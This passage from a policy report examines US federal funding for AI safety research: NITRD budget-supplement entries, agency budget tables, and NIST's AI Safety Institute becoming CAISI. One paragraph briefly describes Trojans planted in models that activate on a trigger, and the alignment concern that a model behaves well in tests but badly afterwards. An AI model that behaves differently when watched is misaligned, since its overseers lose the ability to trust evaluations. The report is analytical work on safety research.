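| Other | 2 | Planning for AI test beds, an NIH committee on biotechnology |

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning is typical of the first group. DARPA wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network learns from examples and is good at tasks such as recognising objects in video, but engineers can't easily check what it has learned or predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. A symbolic system follows explicit rules that people can inspect, but it handles messy data poorly. A drone that combined the two might use a neural network to identify its surroundings and a rule-based component to decide whether a manoeuvre is safe.

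Another DARPA programme, Learning Introspective Control, deals with events that a machine's designers didn't predict. The control software has to notice when the machine stops behaving as expected, perhaps because of damage, and adjust while it keeps running. The third DARPA entry concerns ways to transfer skills from rough simulations to real machines quickly enough for "same-day autonomy". It is less closely related, since its description doesn't mention safety.

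Only one entry, from NIST, mentions general-purpose models. It is about extending NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. For these models, secure development includes protecting the training data from tampering and protecting the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. Executive Order 14110 called for this extension, and NIST published it in July 2024, four months before the supplement came out.

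NIST's "Standards Report" also matches a task in the order. Its description refers to "existing standards, tools, methods, and practices" without giving their purpose. The order uses almost the same words to introduce a report on how to authenticate and label AI-generated content.

Several other entries fit poorly. An Air Force navigation project, "Integrity and Safety of PNT Solutions", has the same description as the Army's helicopter project: "Develops an assurance and trust framework for an autonomous Apache." This is presumably a copying error, so the entry doesn't describe the navigation project's work. The NIH committee advises the agency's director on emerging biotechnologies. NASA's entry is about protecting aviation from false GPS signals and other attacks. Five of the 17 entries mention neither AI nor automation.

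### How much concerns advanced general-purpose models

The 2023 Strategic Plan describes Strategy 4 mainly as research on testing and verifying AI systems and protecting them from attack. The supplement's entries under Priority 4 cover both subjects but focus heavily on vehicles and weapons. The plan's safety chapter also briefly acknowledges existential risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. None of the entries addresses that risk directly.

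None of the 17 entries mentions alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The entry on secure development comes closest to the relevant models, but it covers how companies build and protect them, and a secure model could still pursue the wrong goal.

Some of the military research might carry over to language models. Researchers working on autonomous aircraft and on language models both need ways to check how a trained system will behave in new situations. But a helicopter has a defined job and a limited set of controls, so engineers can write down much of what counts as safe flight. Writing such a specification is much harder for a model that can produce software or follow instructions on almost any subject.

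The supplement's programme descriptions are only about a sentence long, so they can leave out relevant grants within broad programmes. NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, for example, funds projects across computing, mathematics and the social sciences. The supplement is therefore good evidence that agencies did not use alignment as a heading for organising their work, but weaker evidence that they funded no alignment research.

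### Safety work under other headings

The government's most direct work on general-purpose models is outside Priority 4. The table gives the main examples from the supplement and Appendix C.

| Work | Agencies | Where the council lists it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | NIST | Priority 8 (partnerships) and Priority 3 (ethical, legal and societal implications) |
| Guidelines for red-teaming | NIST | Priority 5 (datasets and test environments) |
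| Benchmarks for harmful capabilities | NIST | Priority 6 (standards and benchmarks) |
| Evaluation of open and closed AI models | National Nuclear Security Administration | Priority 8 |
| Mathematical basis for verifying AI | National Nuclear Security Administration | Priority 3 |
| Detection of Trojans in AI | IARPA, NIST | AI group's joint activities, and the software chapter |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF | Big data chapter, and digital health in Appendix C |

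Some of these placements are defensible, because the nine priorities overlap and the council had to put each piece of work somewhere. The AI Safety Institute worked through a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, so it was a partnership as well as a safety project. Benchmarks for harmful capabilities similarly fit under both benchmarks and safety.

The work on Trojans is more relevant to alignment than its position in the supplement suggests. A Trojan is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a model behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, though this behaviour may arise without anyone planting it.

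Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an NSF programme on AI safety in the strict sense, has the oddest placement. In the main document, the National Science and Technology Council describes it as research on systems "in which safety is ensured with high levels of confidence" and includes it among the big data group's examples. Appendix C lists it under digital health, in a priority about privacy. It doesn't appear in the AI inventory.

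NSF launched the programme in 2023 with $20 million for two rounds of grants, part of it from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker. Applicants could propose ways to inspect a model's internal logic for unexpected behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. That work is closer to alignment research than almost anything under Priority 4. The second deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF doesn't appear to have opened a third round. Grants from the first two may still be running, since NSF awards often last three years or more. The FY2026 supplement doesn't show what became of the programme.

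### Why there is no safety total

The budget tables divide money by category, not by priority, and the entries in Appendix C have no amounts. Even if every entry had an amount, a total for AI safety would be hard to defend. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, for example, appears in the chapters on networks, AI, big data, software and digital health, and someone would have to decide how much of it to count as AI safety.

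The closest thing to safety figures in the supplement is the council's list of reasons for budget changes of more than $10 million between FY2024 and FY2025. Four of the increases have some connection to safety.

| Agency | Increase ($ million) | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 43.5 | An AI initiative in the President's budget |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 30.0 | Computing infrastructure for testing AI systems |
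| Energy Department | 28.8 | Trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for computational science, fellowships |
| Department of Homeland Security | 16.0 | AI security and assurance, software assurance, data security and privacy |
| Sum | 118.3 | |

The $118.3 million is a sum of budget changes, not a safety budget. It leaves out what agencies were already spending and any programme whose budget changed by less than the threshold. The Energy Department's increase includes fellowships for mathematicians and computer scientists, and the department doesn't give the share for trustworthy AI. The department and its nuclear security agency account for half of the sum but have no entries under Priority 4.

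The nuclear security agency's funding increase has the clearest link to advanced models. It was for the first stage of a partly cloud-based facility where staff could attack and defend "state-of-the-art open source and industry AI systems". The planned tests covered uses of AI connected with physical force, critical infrastructure, insider threats and export controls. The money would pay for ways to find dangerous behaviour in existing models, which is useful but different from research on building safer ones.

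Homeland Security's request is an increase or a decrease depending on the starting year. Funding for AI work within the department's cybersecurity research fell from $35.2 million in FY2023 to $16.0 million in FY2024. The FY2025 request of $32.2 million was about double the FY2024 figure but still below the FY2023 level. The requested increase of $16.2 million almost equals the $16 million in the explanation, so the department seems to have counted all of that money as AI, including the parts for ordinary software and privacy.

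DARPA's core AI budget moves the other way. The request was $32.8 million below the FY2024 enacted amount, and the council attributes the fall to the completion of five programmes. Three of them dealt with assurance or robustness:

- Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) developed defences against inputs that fool a model, such as an image with tiny changes that make a classifier see the wrong object.
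- Assured Autonomy looked for evidence that machines with learning components would operate safely, including after they had learned something new.
- Automated Rapid Certification of Software aimed to speed up the review of evidence that software is fit for use.

The other two were Machine Common Sense and a programme on AI that works in teams with people. Subtracting the whole $32.8 million fall from the earlier sum would give $85.5 million, but that is no better a measure of safety spending, because the council doesn't divide the fall among the five programmes. DARPA programmes normally end after a few years, and the agency's newer work on neuro-symbolic systems shares some of Assured Autonomy's aims, so the end of these programmes is weak evidence that DARPA was losing interest in the subject.

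### Independent estimates

No independent estimate of total federal spending on AI safety research appears to exist. Outside groups have instead picked out single items from budget documents. The day after the FY2025 request came out, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, welcomed $50 million for the AI Safety Institute and $37 million for the nuclear security agency in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The think tank IAPS analysed three parts of the request, including $65 million for the Commerce Department, in *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*.

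These figures can't be added together. NIST and its institute belong to the Commerce Department, so the $65 million and the $50 million overlap. The White House described the $65 million as money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", which is much broader than safety research.

A proper estimate of spending on safety research would require classifying individual grants and contracts, and the result would depend heavily on how safety is defined. The total could be very large if it includes all work on reliable autonomous vehicles and secure software. But the easily identified amounts for research on controlling advanced general-purpose models are tiny beside the $3.3 billion request for all AI research. NSF's $20 million programme covered two rounds of grants, and the AI Safety Institute had up to $10 million a year.

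### How much was for the AI Safety Institute

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) gives the fullest account of the agency's request. NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million, which would have raised its budget for this work from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and its positions from 28 to 72. The supplement's $43.5 million increase seems to be for the same initiative.

Part of the money was for the AI Safety Institute, which would write guidelines, develop benchmarks and evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. The institute would also run competitions to improve red-teaming and watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. The rest was for research on evaluation, new test facilities, guidance on transparency, and help for organisations that use NIST's risk framework. NIST did not say how the money would be split, so the Center for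 AI Policy's figure of $50 million for the institute appears to include roughly the whole increase.

More than half of the increase, $27.5 million, would have gone to grants and research contracts outside the agency. The only performance target was the number of benchmarks that NIST would evaluate with its new test facilities, rising from three in 2025 to 12 in 2029. This would have measured how much the facilities were used, not whether the work made any AI system safer.

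### What the agencies received

The National Science and Technology Council published later figures for all four agencies in the FY2026 supplement. The next table compares these figures with the original request, in millions of dollars. The Homeland Security row covers AI work within cybersecurity research, and the other rows cover core AI.

| Agency | FY2024 enacted | FY2024 actual | FY2025 requested | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested |
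|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 41.3 | 41.6 | 84.8 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 28.0 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Energy Department | 157.7 | 291.6 | 186.5 | 401.1 | 313.3 |
| Homeland Security | 16.0 | 16.0 | 32.2 | 23.4 | 31.0 |

The nuclear security agency appears to have received far more than President Biden requested, but at least part of the difference comes from a change in what the agency counted or how it spent existing money, because its FY2024 figure also more than doubled between the two editions. On the later figures, its AI spending grew by $19.9 million in FY2025, less than the $30.0 million increase in the request. The table also doesn't separate safety testing from the agency's use of AI to cut the cost and time of developing nuclear warheads, so it is unclear whether the test facility went ahead.

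The Department of Homeland Security received a little under half of the increase it had sought. President Trump's FY2026 request then included $31.0 million for the department's AI work in cybersecurity, close to what President Biden had requested a year earlier. Both administrations evidently supported this kind of security research.

NIST did much worse, as its core AI spending rose by $5.5 million in FY2025, about an eighth of the requested increase. Congress had already cut NIST's research funding from $890 million to $857 million in FY2024, and the agency planned to take up to $10 million of the reduced amount for the AI Safety Institute, according to a June 2024 presentation by NIST's Christopher Szakal. In a May 2025 letter, a coalition was still asking Congress for the $47.7 million that NIST had first requested more than a year earlier (Public Knowledge, 2025).

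The new administration proposed a large cut to NIST as a whole, but not to its core AI research. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million for the agency, about $628 million (43%) below the FY2024 level. The request for core AI research was slightly higher than the FY2025 estimate.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The department still assigned it to evaluate cyber, biological and chemical risks. That September the center published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them easier to hijack or manipulate than the American models it used for comparison.

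The emphasis did change. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave the center five areas of focus:

- adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- international conditions that favour American AI;
- competition between the United States and China;
- secure deployment of American AI;
- protection of American AI from adversaries.

Two of the five aims concern security, and the other three concern adoption or competition. None mentions safety or alignment. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can serve several of these aims, since a test for cyberattack skills helps both in judging a foreign rival and in deciding whether an American model is safe to release. But research meant mainly to keep a model under its developers' control doesn't clearly fit any of them.

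Congress rejected the proposed cut to NIST for FY2026 and gave the agency $1.85 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, lawmakers directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, with up to $10 million for CAISI. Congress therefore set a minimum for the wider AI programme but not for CAISI, whose ceiling was the same as the AI Safety Institute's under President Biden.

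A larger budget has since drawn support. At a House hearing in January 2026, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to House appropriators, urging them to fully fund NIST's AI work in FY2027, including research on interpretability and testing.

The administration's FY2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The stated reasons are faster innovation, global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June 2026 would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make CAISI an agency of the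 department, and recommend what powers and funding it should have.
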